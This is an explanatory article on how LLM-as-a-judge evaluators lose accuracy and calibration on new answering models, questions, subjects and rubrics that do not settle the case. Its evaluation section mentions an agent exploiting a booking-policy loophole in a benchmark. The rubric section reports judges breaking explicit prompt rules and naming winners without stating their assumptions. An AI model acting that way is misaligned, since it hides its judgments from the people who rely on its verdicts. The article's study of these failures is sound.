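# How LLM judges fail on cases unlike those they were built or checked on

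## What is an LLM judge, and what makes a case new to it?

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores, classifies or compares answers, usually from other language models. Human graders are slow and cost far more. Older automatic measures mostly count the words an answer shares with a reference text, which works badly for stories, conversations and other tasks with many good answers. An LLM judge can instead apply criteria written in ordinary language. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the method broadly as a model taking an item with some context and producing an evaluation, which may be a number, a label, a choice or a sentence.

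### What goes in and what comes out

The judge's prompt usually contains a question, one or two candidate answers to judge, and a rubric (the written criteria for the verdict). Sometimes it also contains a reference answer, which the evaluator supplies as correct. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) lists the possible outputs as a result, an explanation of the result, and feedback on how to improve the answer. Many judges return only the result.

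In one template from the survey by Gu and colleagues, the judge rates a news summary from 1 to 5 on each of four qualities. In another, which uses pairwise judging, it sees two summaries of the same article and picks the better one, without having to give a reason. The two formats can give different results. Li and colleagues point out that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, but not reliably prefer the first when comparing the two directly. They also note that a judge without a reference answer has to rely on what it learned in training, which is not enough in some fields.

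An LLM judge can be a general model given instructions but no extra training (a prompted judge) or a model trained further on examples of judgments (a fine-tuned judge). Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, describe the usual way to train a fine-tuned judge. Developers start with questions, pairs of responses and the correct verdict for each pair. A stronger "teacher" model writes out judgments, which the developers sort into right and wrong ones. They then train the new judge to imitate the right ones, to prefer the right ones over the wrong ones, or both. Developers fine-tune because a small fine-tuned judge can match a much larger prompted one and is less prone to some familiar biases.

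"New" can mean different things for fine-tuned and prompted judges. The builder of a fine-tuned judge has a list of its training cases, so a new case can be defined as one unlike those. Hardly anyone who writes a prompt for a commercial model knows what data the model was trained on, so in practice a case is new to a prompted judge if it is unlike the cases on which somebody checked the judge's verdicts.

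Developers use judges to compare models on benchmarks. Singh and colleagues mention that judges can also supply the reward signal in training and check several attempts at a problem while a model is answering. Companies also use judges to evaluate their products. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes how Descript, which makes a video editor, moved from manual grading to LLM graders whose criteria its product team wrote. The effect of a bad verdict depends on how the judge is used. On a benchmark it misplaces a model in a ranking, and in training it becomes part of what the next model learns.

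### Five ways for a case to be new

Suppose a team finds that a judge picks the correct answer nine times in ten on school algebra problems answered by last year's models, and now wants to use it on something else. A novel case is a question or answer unlike those the judge was trained or checked on. Cases can be novel in several ways.

The *answering model* may be new. The problems are the same, but a newer model writes the answers, and its mistakes may be harder to spot. Or the *question* may be new, such as another problem from the same course that the judge was not built or checked on. Singh and colleagues test both, treating questions and responses as separate sources of change.

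The *subject* may be new, as when the team uses its algebra judge on contract law. Afrin and Shihab (2026) study changes of this size in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. Using eight domains, including grade-school mathematics, computer code and summaries of conversations, they ask whether a correction to the judge's confidence, fitted in one domain, still works in another.

A fourth kind of case is one *the rubric does not settle*. Suppose the rubric lists accuracy and brevity as criteria without ranking them, and one answer is more accurate while the other is shorter. More subject knowledge would not help the judge, because there is no correct verdict until someone decides which quality counts for more. Until then, the judge's accuracy on the case cannot be measured either. Anthropic's test for a well-specified task is whether two experts in the field, working independently, would reach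 the same verdict.

Finally, a correct answer may come in an *unusual form*. For example, the reference solution may solve a pair of equations by substitution, while the candidate answer solves them by drawing a graph. Anthropic describes a case from a flight-booking problem in a customer-service benchmark. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy that got the user a better result than the expected solution did, but it failed the evaluation as written. Any fixed grader can make this error, whether it is a language model or a few lines of code.

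All five are forms of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a judge was trained or checked on and the cases it is now given. Cases that differ in this way are called "out of distribution". The kinds overlap in practice (a stronger model is probably more likely to produce a correct answer nobody foresaw), but an experiment that varies one of them is weak evidence about the others. A judge that grades a new algebra problem well may be very poor at grading contract law, and even a judge with a thorough knowledge of contract law can't get a verdict from a rubric that doesn't settle the case.

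### Two meanings of "calibration"

An evaluator can ask a judge to write, alongside its verdict, the probability that the verdict is right. This is the judge's stated confidence. A judge is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the verdicts it gives 80% confidence are right. If fewer are right, it is overconfident. Afrin and Shihab stress that calibration is specific to a distribution of cases. A judge that is calibrated on one set of cases may therefore be miscalibrated on another.

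(Their own experiments use a close relative of this number. They ask for the probability that the *candidate answer* is correct. For a yes-or-no verdict the conversion is easy: a judge that puts 0.1 on the answer being correct is 90% confident in the verdict "wrong".)

Many people instead use "calibrating a judge" to mean bringing its scores into line with human scores. Anthropic uses the word this way when it advises teams to calibrate model-based graders against human experts. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) treats calibration as learning a map from the judge's raw scores to human ratings. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) recommends a very simple map that shifts and stretches a new judge's scores until their mean and spread match those of human annotators on a fixed set of conversations.

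Adjusting a judge's scores to match human averages is useful, but it doesn't show how likely any particular verdict is to be right. For example, if human raters give a batch of conversations 3.5 out of 5 on average and the judge gives 4.2, subtracting 0.7 from each of the judge's scores makes the averages agree. Conversely, a judge that assigns 70% confidence to every verdict and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it is still wrong on three verdicts in ten.

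Calibration and agreement with human scores are closest where human opinion is the only truth available, but they are still distinct. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) measures them separately. Its alignment measure is how far the probabilities inferred from the judge are from the ratings humans gave. Its calibration measure is how well the probabilities for each rating match how often humans give that rating. For example, of the answers with a 30% chance of a human "4", about 30% should get one. "Agreement with human scores" is a good name for alignment, and using it leaves the word "calibration" free for probabilities.

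### Putting a number on the gap

Two measures of calibration come up again and again. The expected calibration error sorts verdicts into groups with similar confidence. In each group it takes the gap between average confidence and the share of verdicts that are right, then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |confidence_g − accuracy_g|

Here n_g is the number of verdicts in group g and N is the total. The Brier score skips the grouping. It takes each stated probability p, subtracts the outcome y (1 if the verdict was right, 0 if it was wrong), squares the difference and averages over all verdicts:

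Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower scores are better on both measures. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applied them and three other measures to 14 models acting as judges.

Suppose a judge gives ten verdicts on familiar cases, each at 0.9 confidence, and nine are right. Each right verdict adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier sum and the wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the Brier score is 0.90 / 10 = 0.09. If the judge gives ten verdicts on new cases at the same confidence and only six are right, the score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33.

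| | Stated confidence | Right verdicts | Calibration gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cases | 0.9, ten times | 9 of 10 | 0 | 0.09 |
| New cases | 0.9, ten times | 6 of 10 | 0.3 | 0.33 |

The judge's output doesn't show the change, because each row has ten verdicts, all with a confidence of 0.9. You need correct labels for the new cases to tell the rows apart, and people usually use a judge because such labels are scarce.

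When every verdict carries the same confidence p and a share a of them is right, the Brier score equals (p − a)² + a(1 − a). For the new cases that is 0.09 + 0.24. The 0.24 comes from the judge being right only six times in ten, and it would remain even if the judge had stated 0.6. The 0.09 comes from the judge stating 0.9 instead. Although this overconfidence adds less to the score, it can cause more of the harm. If a team sends every verdict below 0.8 to a human, a judge that stated 0.6 would have had all ten of these cases reviewed. At 0.9 none are reviewed, and four wrong verdicts go through.

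Neither calibration error nor the Brier score is enough alone. A judge that assigns 0.7 confidence to every verdict and is right seven times in ten has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.21. Another judge with the same overall accuracy gives half its verdicts 0.9 confidence and is right on nine in ten of them, and gives the rest 0.5 and is right on half of them. Its calibration error is also zero, but its Brier score is 0.17 because its confidence scores help separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones. Afrin and Shihab make the Brier score one of their two primary measures partly so that an uninformative judge can't look strong just by matching its confidence to its average accuracy. They also warn that the expected calibration error depends on how the analyst groups the verdicts.

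A judge that is right 90% of the time will get six or fewer out of ten cases right a little over 1% of the time. Ten labelled verdicts are therefore enough to raise a strong suspicion that a judge's accuracy has dropped, but far too few to tell whether the true drop is 0.1 or 0.4.

### How calibration drifts

Calibration drift is the loss of agreement between confidence and accuracy when the cases or the judge change. Medical statisticians have used the term for models that predict a patient's risk. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe EuroSCORE, which estimates the chance of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland in 2001, it predicted an average risk of 5.6%, while 4.1% of patients died. By 2011, it predicted 7.6%, while 2.8% died. Its ability to rank patients by risk showed no systematic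 decline over the same years, so a hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed the growing gap between predicted and actual deaths.

EuroSCORE drifted because surgery and its patients changed, and a judge can drift in the same way even if nobody alters it. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) define "judge drift" in *PromptOps* as a fixed judge's loss of agreement with the intended human standard as the stream of cases changes. New user behaviour or a new company policy can cause it. They measure the average distance between the judge's score and the human score on a 1-to-5 scale, and by "recalibrating" they mean rewriting the judge's prompt. Their evidence therefore concerns agreement with human scores, and the judge's stated confidence would need a separate test. Statisticians divide such changes into covariate shift, where the inputs change; label shift, where the mix of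 correct answers changes; and conditional shift, where the relation between inputs and correct answers changes.

The other cause is a change in the judge, as when a provider updates the model or an engineer edits the prompt. To isolate this cause, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, scored a fixed pool of machine-learning research proposals with the older and newer versions of three open-weight models. The newer Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Mistral-Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in its top 30% changed between versions. It still wrote a separate, specific justification for each proposal, so someone reading the justifications would have had little reason to suspect a problem. On a set of code reviews, the newer Mistral-Small could still tell good work from bad, so a check on one kind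 of case can miss a fault that shows up on another.

These are again changes in scores, but they affect confidence fairly directly, because any formula that corrects a judge's numbers was fitted to the old judge's numbers. A new formula can correct for a judge that is uniformly more lenient, but not for one that gives nearly every case the same score, because those scores barely distinguish one case from another.

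When an average score moves, a team may not know whether its product got worse or its judge changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two causes with a fixed set of human-labelled items that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. The items and labels never change, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the labels moves, the judge must have changed. When Li swapped one Gemini version for another, the method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. Because the items are fixed, however, the method can't detect problems that come only from new cases. In the worked example above, the fixed items would all be familiar, and the judge would still get nine out of ten of them right.

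## How much accuracy do judges lose on new questions and new kinds of answer?

Singh and colleagues designed their shelf-life experiments to measure this for fine-tuned judges, varying the answering models and the questions separately.

### How the shelf-life experiments worked

The questions all have known answers and came from DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, including law, business and philosophy. Nine open-weight models answered each question 20 times, and their success rates fell into two clusters. On DeepScaleR, the four weaker models were right 17% to 26% of the time, and the five stronger ones 42% to 50%. The stronger models tend to be newer, so "weak" and "strong" stand in for older and newer models.

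Each case pairs a correct answer with an incorrect answer from the same model, so a judge can't succeed by recognising which of two models is better. The weak and strong sets contain the same questions. Singh and colleagues trained separate judges on weak answers and on strong answers, using Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B as base models. The judges learned to imitate GPT-4o's correct judgments (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), to prefer them to its incorrect ones (direct preference optimization, or DPO), or both.

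The judge sees every test pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time, and scores a point only if it picks the correct answer both times. A judge that guessed at random would score 25%, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero. This scoring rule is partly why the accuracies below look low.

Write J_weak for a judge trained on weak answers, J_strong for one trained on strong answers, and Acc_strong(J_weak) for the accuracy of the first judge on strong answers. The main measures are all differences between two accuracies:

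FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

RefreshAdvantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak)

BackCompatibility = Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

QuestionGen = Acc_unseen(J) − Acc_seen(J)

FutureProof is the change in an old judge's accuracy when it grades newer models' answers. RefreshAdvantage is the accuracy that retraining on those answers would add. BackCompatibility is the effect on accuracy of using the retrained judge on the old answers. QuestionGen compares the judge's accuracy on questions that weren't in its training with its accuracy on questions that were, using new answers to both from the kind of model the judge trained on.

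### New answers to the same kind of question

All nine judges trained on weak answers to DeepScaleR questions did worse on strong answers. The table gives their raw accuracies, in per cent, on questions that were not in the training data.

| Base model | Training | J_weak on weak answers | J_weak on strong answers | J_strong on strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 30.8 | 27.8 | |
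| | SFT | 46.1 | 41.9 | 42.2 |
| | DPO | 39.4 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
| | SFT+DPO | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Ministral-8B | none | 33.8 | 29.1 | |
| | SFT | 45.9 | 41.9 | 43.9 |
| | DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | 59.2 |
| | SFT+DPO | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.9 |
| Mistral-24B | none | 40.8 | 38.0 | |
| | SFT | 47.5 | 46.6 | 47.7 |
| | DPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| | SFT+DPO | 71.4 | 65.2 | 71.1 |

(In the rows marked "none" the base model judges without any judge training, so the first two columns are simply its accuracy on weak and strong answers.)

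FutureProof ranges from −0.9 to −6.2 points and averages −3.6. A stronger model's mistakes are probably harder to spot, and this may explain most of the drop. The untrained base models also do worse on strong answers, by 3.5 points on average, even though they never trained on the weak answers and so have no training that would make the strong ones newer to them.

The judges trained on strong answers give clearer evidence. The base models do better on weak answers than on strong ones, and if difficulty were the only difference, these judges should too. But eight of the nine do worse on weak answers, by 1.3 to 3.4 points. Training evidently makes a judge better at the kind of answer it trained on, and some of that skill doesn't carry over to other kinds.

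RefreshAdvantage also avoids the difficulty problem, because both judges score the same cases. It is positive for all nine, ranging from 0.3 to 7.6 points and averaging 4.1. In their text, Singh and colleagues attribute the 7.6-point gain to Mistral-24B with DPO and conclude that larger judges gain more from retraining with that recipe. But in their table of raw scores, that judge gains 4.4 points, and Ministral-8B with SFT+DPO gains 7.6. The table still shows that retraining helps, but it contradicts the claim about size, because the largest gain under DPO alone is 7.0 points, for an 8-billion-parameter model.

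Retrained judges lose little accuracy on old answers. BackCompatibility, which measures this change, ranges from −3.3 to +2.1 points and averages about −1, so a team that replaces its judge can mostly use the new one for older models too. The scores of individual models might still shift enough to matter in a close ranking.

A team could also keep the old judge and train it a little more on strong answers, which takes fewer training steps. Singh and colleagues tried this "continual training" with DPO on DeepScaleR, and FutureProof improved for all three base models. But FutureProof is a difference, so it also improves when a judge gets worse on the old, weak answers. On unseen questions, the extra training raised accuracy on strong answers by 3.3 points for Llama and 0.7 for Mistral-24B, with no gain for Ministral, while accuracy on weak answers fell by 1.1 points for Ministral and 1.7 for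 Mistral-24B. On strong answers, all three ended up roughly four points below a judge trained on strong answers from the start. With a different setting for how far training could move the judge, two of them lost accuracy on strong answers. The method helped more consistently on questions from the training set, where all three gained 2.5 to 3.3 points.

The effects on MMLU-Pro go in the same direction but are smaller. The six judges tested there lost between 0.1 and 1.8 points on strong answers, and retraining added 1.3 to 4.4. Singh and colleagues suggest that changing the answering model matters less for knowledge questions than for long mathematical arguments.

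### New questions from the same source

These judges lost more accuracy on new questions than on new kinds of answer. On DeepScaleR, accuracy was lower on unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, and the average drop was 4.9 points. The most accurate judge, Mistral-24B with SFT+DPO and strong answers, had the largest drop, from 81.3% on seen questions to 71.1% on unseen ones. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy dropped in all 12 comparisons, by 1.1 to 4.5 points.

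Difficulty doesn't explain much of this loss, because the untrained base models score almost the same on both sets of DeepScaleR questions, with an average difference of 0.3 points. So the trained judges must have learned something specific to the questions they saw. The most obvious possibility is that a judge trained on several pairs of solutions to a problem has learned the correct final number and can mark new solutions to that problem without following the argument. This would explain why the best-trained judges lose the most accuracy, but the experiment doesn't test it.

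If this is correct, the 81.3% did not measure judging ability, and 71.1% is the figure to expect in use. A developer who checks a fine-tuned judge on new answers to its training questions will overestimate its accuracy. The unseen questions here also come from the same dataset as the training questions, so they are about as similar to them as new questions can be. Accuracy could fall by far more than five points on a new subject.

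The experiments have other limits. The judges have 8 to 24 billion parameters, far fewer than the models many evaluators now prompt as judges. Singh and colleagues did not test judges trained by reinforcement learning. Every question has a checkable answer, so the results can't show how the accuracy of a judge of essays or medical advice would change over time. The researchers kept only questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, which favoured questions of middling difficulty for that model. They measured only accuracy, so the results don't show whether the judges stayed calibrated.

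### Why earlier studies disagreed about generalisation

Two years earlier, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) had reported a much better result in *JudgeLM*. They fine-tuned judges of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on 100,000 questions with pairs of answers and GPT-4's judgments, then tested them on a dataset built for a different judge, PandaLM. About 49% of the 999 PandaLM items belonged to categories missing from JudgeLM's own data, such as business, summarising and factual questions. The largest JudgeLM agreed with human annotators on 75.2% of the items, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4 and 59.3% for PandaLM.

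This is good evidence that a fine-tuned judge can handle new types of question. But it only compares JudgeLM with other judges on unfamiliar questions, so JudgeLM could have lost much of its accuracy there and still come first. The answers in both datasets also came from the same generation of open models, including LLaMA, and the task was still to choose between two answers to one question. JudgeLM did worse when Zhu and colleagues changed the form of the input. A small version trained and tested with reference answers agreed with GPT-4 on 80.2% of cases. A version trained without references and then given them agreed on only 73.1%, less than when it was tested without them. Training on both formats fixed this.

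Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested JudgeLM, PandaLM and two other fine-tuned judges on one another's test sets. Their numbers partly support the JudgeLM claim. The 7-billion-parameter JudgeLM scored 68.2% on PandaLM's test set, almost level with PandaLM's 69.0%. (A newer GPT-4 scored 75.8%, so the 33-billion-parameter JudgeLM's lead over its teacher depended on which GPT-4 one used.)

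The judges did poorly when the task changed. Prometheus, a judge trained to score single answers, had a correlation of 0.86 with the reference scores on its own test set, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. When Huang and colleagues asked it to choose between two answers, it was right 25% of the time on JudgeLM's test set. Having it score each answer separately and then comparing the scores raised its accuracy to 54%, still far below JudgeLM's 82%. On conversations with several turns, the four judges scored between 49% and 55%, and GPT-4 scored 67%. On test sets where the wrong answer looks more polished than the right one, all four scored below the 50% expected from guessing, while GPT-4 scored 64% to 77%.

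Huang and colleagues concluded that a fine-tuned judge is a "task-specific classifier". To support this, they trained DeBERTa, a much smaller model that outputs only a label, on JudgeLM's data. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test set, nearly the same as a full language model trained on those data, and its verdicts were much closer to that model's than to GPT-4's. Replacing the original prompt with one that told the judge to assess factual accuracy or toxicity specifically also made little difference to the scores of the two judges they tested this way. A judge that ignores its instructions can still do well on a new subject if the old instructions suit that subject.

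The studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. JudgeLM handled new subjects when the task and the answering models were familiar, whereas Huang and colleagues changed the task. The dispute continues with *FairJudge* (2026), which describes fine-tuned judges of 2 to 8 billion parameters that match or beat earlier judge models on three benchmarks, and presents this as a sign that judge training generalises across settings. Like the JudgeLM test, however, it ranks judges against each other, and measuring how much accuracy a judge loses requires comparing its results on new cases with its own results on familiar ones.

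### Do large prompted judges escape the problem?

GPT-4 did better than the fine-tuned judges when the task changed, and it has no set of training judgments to overfit. But a large general model can still misjudge whether an answer is correct when it couldn't answer the question itself.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss of accuracy directly. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each question. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers, and the researchers dropped the 14% with no clear consensus. The models acting as judges had also answered the questions, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge had got right from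 those it had got wrong.

They measure agreement with the human experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows kappa for pairwise judging, in which exactly one of the two candidate answers is correct.

| Judge | Could answer; no reference | Could not answer; no reference | Could not answer; own answer as reference | Could not answer; expert reference |
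|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o's agreement with the experts fell from 0.78 to 0.30 on questions it had answered wrongly, and Phi-4 did no better than chance. Wrong answers were common, since even GPT-4o, the best of the six models, got only 68% of the finance questions right.

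With a correct reference answer in the prompt, GPT-4o's agreement on the same questions rose to 0.83 (last column of the table), so it had mainly lacked the answer. This counts against the explanation that these questions are simply harder to judge, whatever the judge knows. Giving a judge its own wrong answer as the reference helped none of the judges and made most of them worse. A small judge with expert references could even outperform GPT-4o without them on the same set of responses.

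The reference has to be correct, but a person needn't have written it. GPT-4o's answers worked nearly as well as the experts' own when humans had checked them. Unchecked references are risky, since 15 of the 40 that GPT-4 wrote for the MT-Bench questions had a wrong result or faulty reasoning. When references contained deliberate mistakes, agreement fell sharply, mostly because judges marked correct answers wrong, although a judge would occasionally override the reference.

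Questions beyond the judge's own ability are a kind of new case that is easy to miss when checking a judge. A judge's accuracy on problems it can solve is a poor guide to its accuracy on problems it can't. Questions about events after the judge's training ended should be an extreme case, because the judge can't have learned the answers. This is an extrapolation from Krumdick and colleagues' result, since their questions tested expertise, not recent knowledge. Newer models would presumably answer more of the finance questions correctly and judge answers to them better. But evaluators tend to write harder questions as models improve, so there will probably still be questions that judges can't answer.

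### Specialist subjects

A prompted judge can be reliable on a specialist subject. *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to mark written answers, and the judge agreed with the consensus of human experts on 89.4% of them. That is good, but probably some way behind one expert working alone. Two experts disagreed on 84 of 925 answers and a third settled each dispute, so an average expert matched the consensus on about 95%. That figure is slightly inflated, because the experts' own votes helped make the consensus. *QuArch* describes the judge's 89.4% as comparable to the 90.9% of answers on which pairs of experts agreed, but the 90.9% measures agreement between two experts, not agreement with the consensus.

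In Polish law the results were much worse. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave three models the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. They scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90%. Another language model graded the exam answers, and its marks differed substantially from the human examiners'. This fits the pattern Krumdick and colleagues found, though a single exam can't show that missing legal knowledge caused the bad grading.

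A model's general ability doesn't reliably predict how well it judges. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the National University of Singapore, tested 14 prompted judges on feedback that language models had written about 366 faulty Python programs. Most of the judges accepted nearly all the feedback, whether right or wrong, and a high rating in general model comparisons did not predict skill at catching the wrong feedback.

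A judge like that can lose accuracy on a new answering model even if its behaviour doesn't change. Suppose it accepts 96% of correct answers and rejects only 25% of incorrect ones. It gives the right verdict 89% of the time when 90% of the answers are correct, but only about 60% of the time when a new model gets half its answers right. Singh and colleagues' experiments can't show this effect because each of their pairs contains exactly one correct answer.

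One remedy is to have people label a small sample of answers and use it to correct the judge's bias across the rest. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. A team that would need 1,000 labelled answers to measure a new model without a judge would still need at least 500 with one. The savings measured in the paper were even smaller.

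## What does a judge do when its rubric does not settle the case?

When a rubric leaves a case open, researchers can't measure the judge's accuracy, but they can check whether the judge names a winner anyway and, if so, whether it states the extra assumption it needed. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the term "silent value completion" for naming a winner in such a case without stating that assumption. They apply the term to the judge's output and make no claim about the model's inner reasoning or intentions.

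Such a case is new only in that the rubric doesn't cover it. The subject can be completely familiar.

### When a rubric supports a verdict

Their example is a pair of answers to the question "How can I get to campus?" Answer A offers two options, walking and the bus, and mentions that walking is free. Answer B recommends one option in a few words. The rubric has four criteria, and each answer meets two of them.

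| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Total for A and B** | | | **0.70 and 0.30** | **0.30 and 0.70** |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under the first weighting and loses by the same margin under the second. The rubric permits both weightings, so it gives no reason to prefer either answer. A judge that picks B has in effect ranked brevity and a clear recommendation above choice and cost. That ranking may be sensible, but a reader who sees only the verdict "B" can't tell that the ranking came from the judge, not the rubric.

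To state the general rule, let x_k be +1 if only A meets criterion k, −1 if only B does, and 0 if they are equal on it. Let w_k be the weight of that criterion, with the weights adding up to 1. A's lead is then

lead(w) = Σ w_k × x_k

The rubric supports A only if this lead is positive under every permitted weighting, and B only if the lead is always negative. In the travel example, the lead ranges from −0.40 to +0.40, so the rubric supports neither.

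A rubric can support a verdict without fixing exact weights. If it required the first two criteria to carry at least 60% of the weight between them, A's lead would be at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and A would be the supported winner. But many rubrics only list criteria that all count for something. Under such a rubric, the only supported winner is an answer that is better on at least one criterion and worse on none, which Pan and colleagues call dominance. In a conflict, each answer is better on some criterion, so the judge would have to add a premise to choose between them.

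### The TradeoffBench experiments

Pan and colleagues built a test set, TradeoffBench, from questions like "Which is larger, 66 or 11?", which are so easy that missing knowledge can't explain a bad verdict. The rubric has five pass-or-fail criteria: correctness, completeness, format, a word limit and the use of a required word. A program writes and checks the answers, so the researchers know which criteria each one meets. The main experiment has 4,200 pairs of answers. In 1,345 of them, the conflict cases, each answer meets a criterion that the other fails. The rest are controls, with one answer dominating in 2,566 pairs and both meeting the same criteria in 289.

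In the main experiment, the judges receive a list of five entries, such as "same, A only, same, B only, same", instead of the answers themselves, along with a complete rule for turning the list into a verdict. If each answer has an advantage, the judge must return "underdetermined". The prompt forbids inventing weights or priorities, or counting which answer wins on more criteria.

Six open-weight models judged the pairs without step-by-step reasoning. All six were right on every control case, but they also named winners in conflict cases.

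| Judge | Winners named in 1,345 conflicts | Same answer chosen after swapping the order |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 1,091 (81%) | 176 |
| Qwen3-8B | 345 (26%) | 72 |
| Phi-4-14B | 301 (22%) | 165 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 237 (18%) | 62 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 140 (10%) | 102 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 119 (9%) | 0 |

The last column comes from a second run in which the researchers swapped the order of the two answers. A judge with a real preference should pick the same answer both times. The six judges did so 577 times, and every time they picked the answer that won on more criteria, although the prompt had forbidden deciding by majority. In the 518 conflicts where each answer won on the same number of criteria, no judge picked the same answer in both runs.

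The majority rule accounts for all 577 choices that stayed the same when the answers were swapped, but these are only about a quarter of the 2,233 winners that the judges named in the original order. The others depended on which answer came first. GLM-4-9B chose the first answer in both orders on 766 pairs. Mistral-Small named a winner only when the answer with more criteria in its favour was also the first one shown.

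Counting how many criteria favour each answer gives every criterion the same weight, though it may look neutral. If four criteria favour A and one favours B, equal weights give A a lead of 0.6. If the lone criterion carries 60% of the weight and the others 10% each, B leads by 0.2. When the lone criterion is correctness, most people would probably want a weighting closer to the second.

This experiment tests whether a judge follows a clear rule, because the prompt told the judges exactly what to do with a conflict, which an ordinary evaluation prompt doesn't do. Pan and colleagues also gave the six models an ordinary prompt, with the full text of the answers, and asked which answer was better overall, allowing a tie. On 849 of the conflicts, the models named a winner between 97% and 100% of the time. They could return only a label, so they couldn't have stated a premise even if they had one.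 Many evaluation pipelines also ask for only a label, so gaps in the rubric go unreported whatever the judge does.

### What reasoning fixes

Reasoning almost eliminates the rule-breaking. Pan and colleagues gave three models all 243 combinations of five criteria, in both orders, in three notations and with three random seeds. With reasoning off, the models named a winner in 2,075 of 9,720 conflicts, or 21%. With reasoning on, they did so twice: Qwen3-8B overlooked an entry favouring B, and EXAONE noted a four-to-one conflict but still gave the majority's verdict. The reasoning models were also right on all 3,402 control cases, so they didn't avoid the error by refusing to decide every case.

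But reasoning can't recover a trade-off that nobody wrote down. To see what a strong judge does without one, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol the actual text of 200 TradeoffBench conflicts in both orders, making 400 cases. With the explicit rule, it named no winners. With the trade-off left unspecified, it named a winner in 176 cases, although it could explain itself and "underdetermined" was one of the permitted labels. It had noticed the problem: its own criterion-by-criterion report showed a conflict in all 400 cases. (The two prompts also asked for different output formats, so the missing rule may not account for the whole difference.)

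Whether it named a winner depended heavily on the count.

| Criteria favouring each answer | Cases | Winner named |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | 148 | 5% |
| 2 against 2 | 24 | 8% |
| 2 against 1 | 156 | 66% |
| 3 against 2 | 6 | 83% |
| 3 against 1 | 42 | 83% |
| 4 against 1 | 24 | 96% |

In the uneven conflicts, every winner GPT-6.1 Sol named was the answer with more criteria in its favour. This much stronger model thus chose the same way as the small models, and here no instruction forbade doing so. Equal weighting is a reasonable premise if the judge states it. GPT-6.1 Sol stated some premise in 52 of the 176 cases, most often that one answer met more criteria. It stated none in 119, or 29.8% of all 400 conflicts, and the other five were ambiguous. In 52 of the 119, it gave no explanation at all.

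TradeoffBench answers are artificial. On real answers, the judge less often named a winner without stating its premise. MultiPref is a dataset in which four people compare each pair of model answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also choose an overall winner. GPT-6.1 Sol judged 73 of its pairs in both orders. It reported a conflict 37 times and named a winner in 36 of those, stating a premise in 29 and no premise in six. When the researchers gave the model the human raters' judgments on each criterion instead of asking for its own, it named a winner in 36 of 45 conflicts and stated a premise in all 36. These numbers are small, but they suggest that how often a judge states its premise depends a good deal on the task and the prompt.

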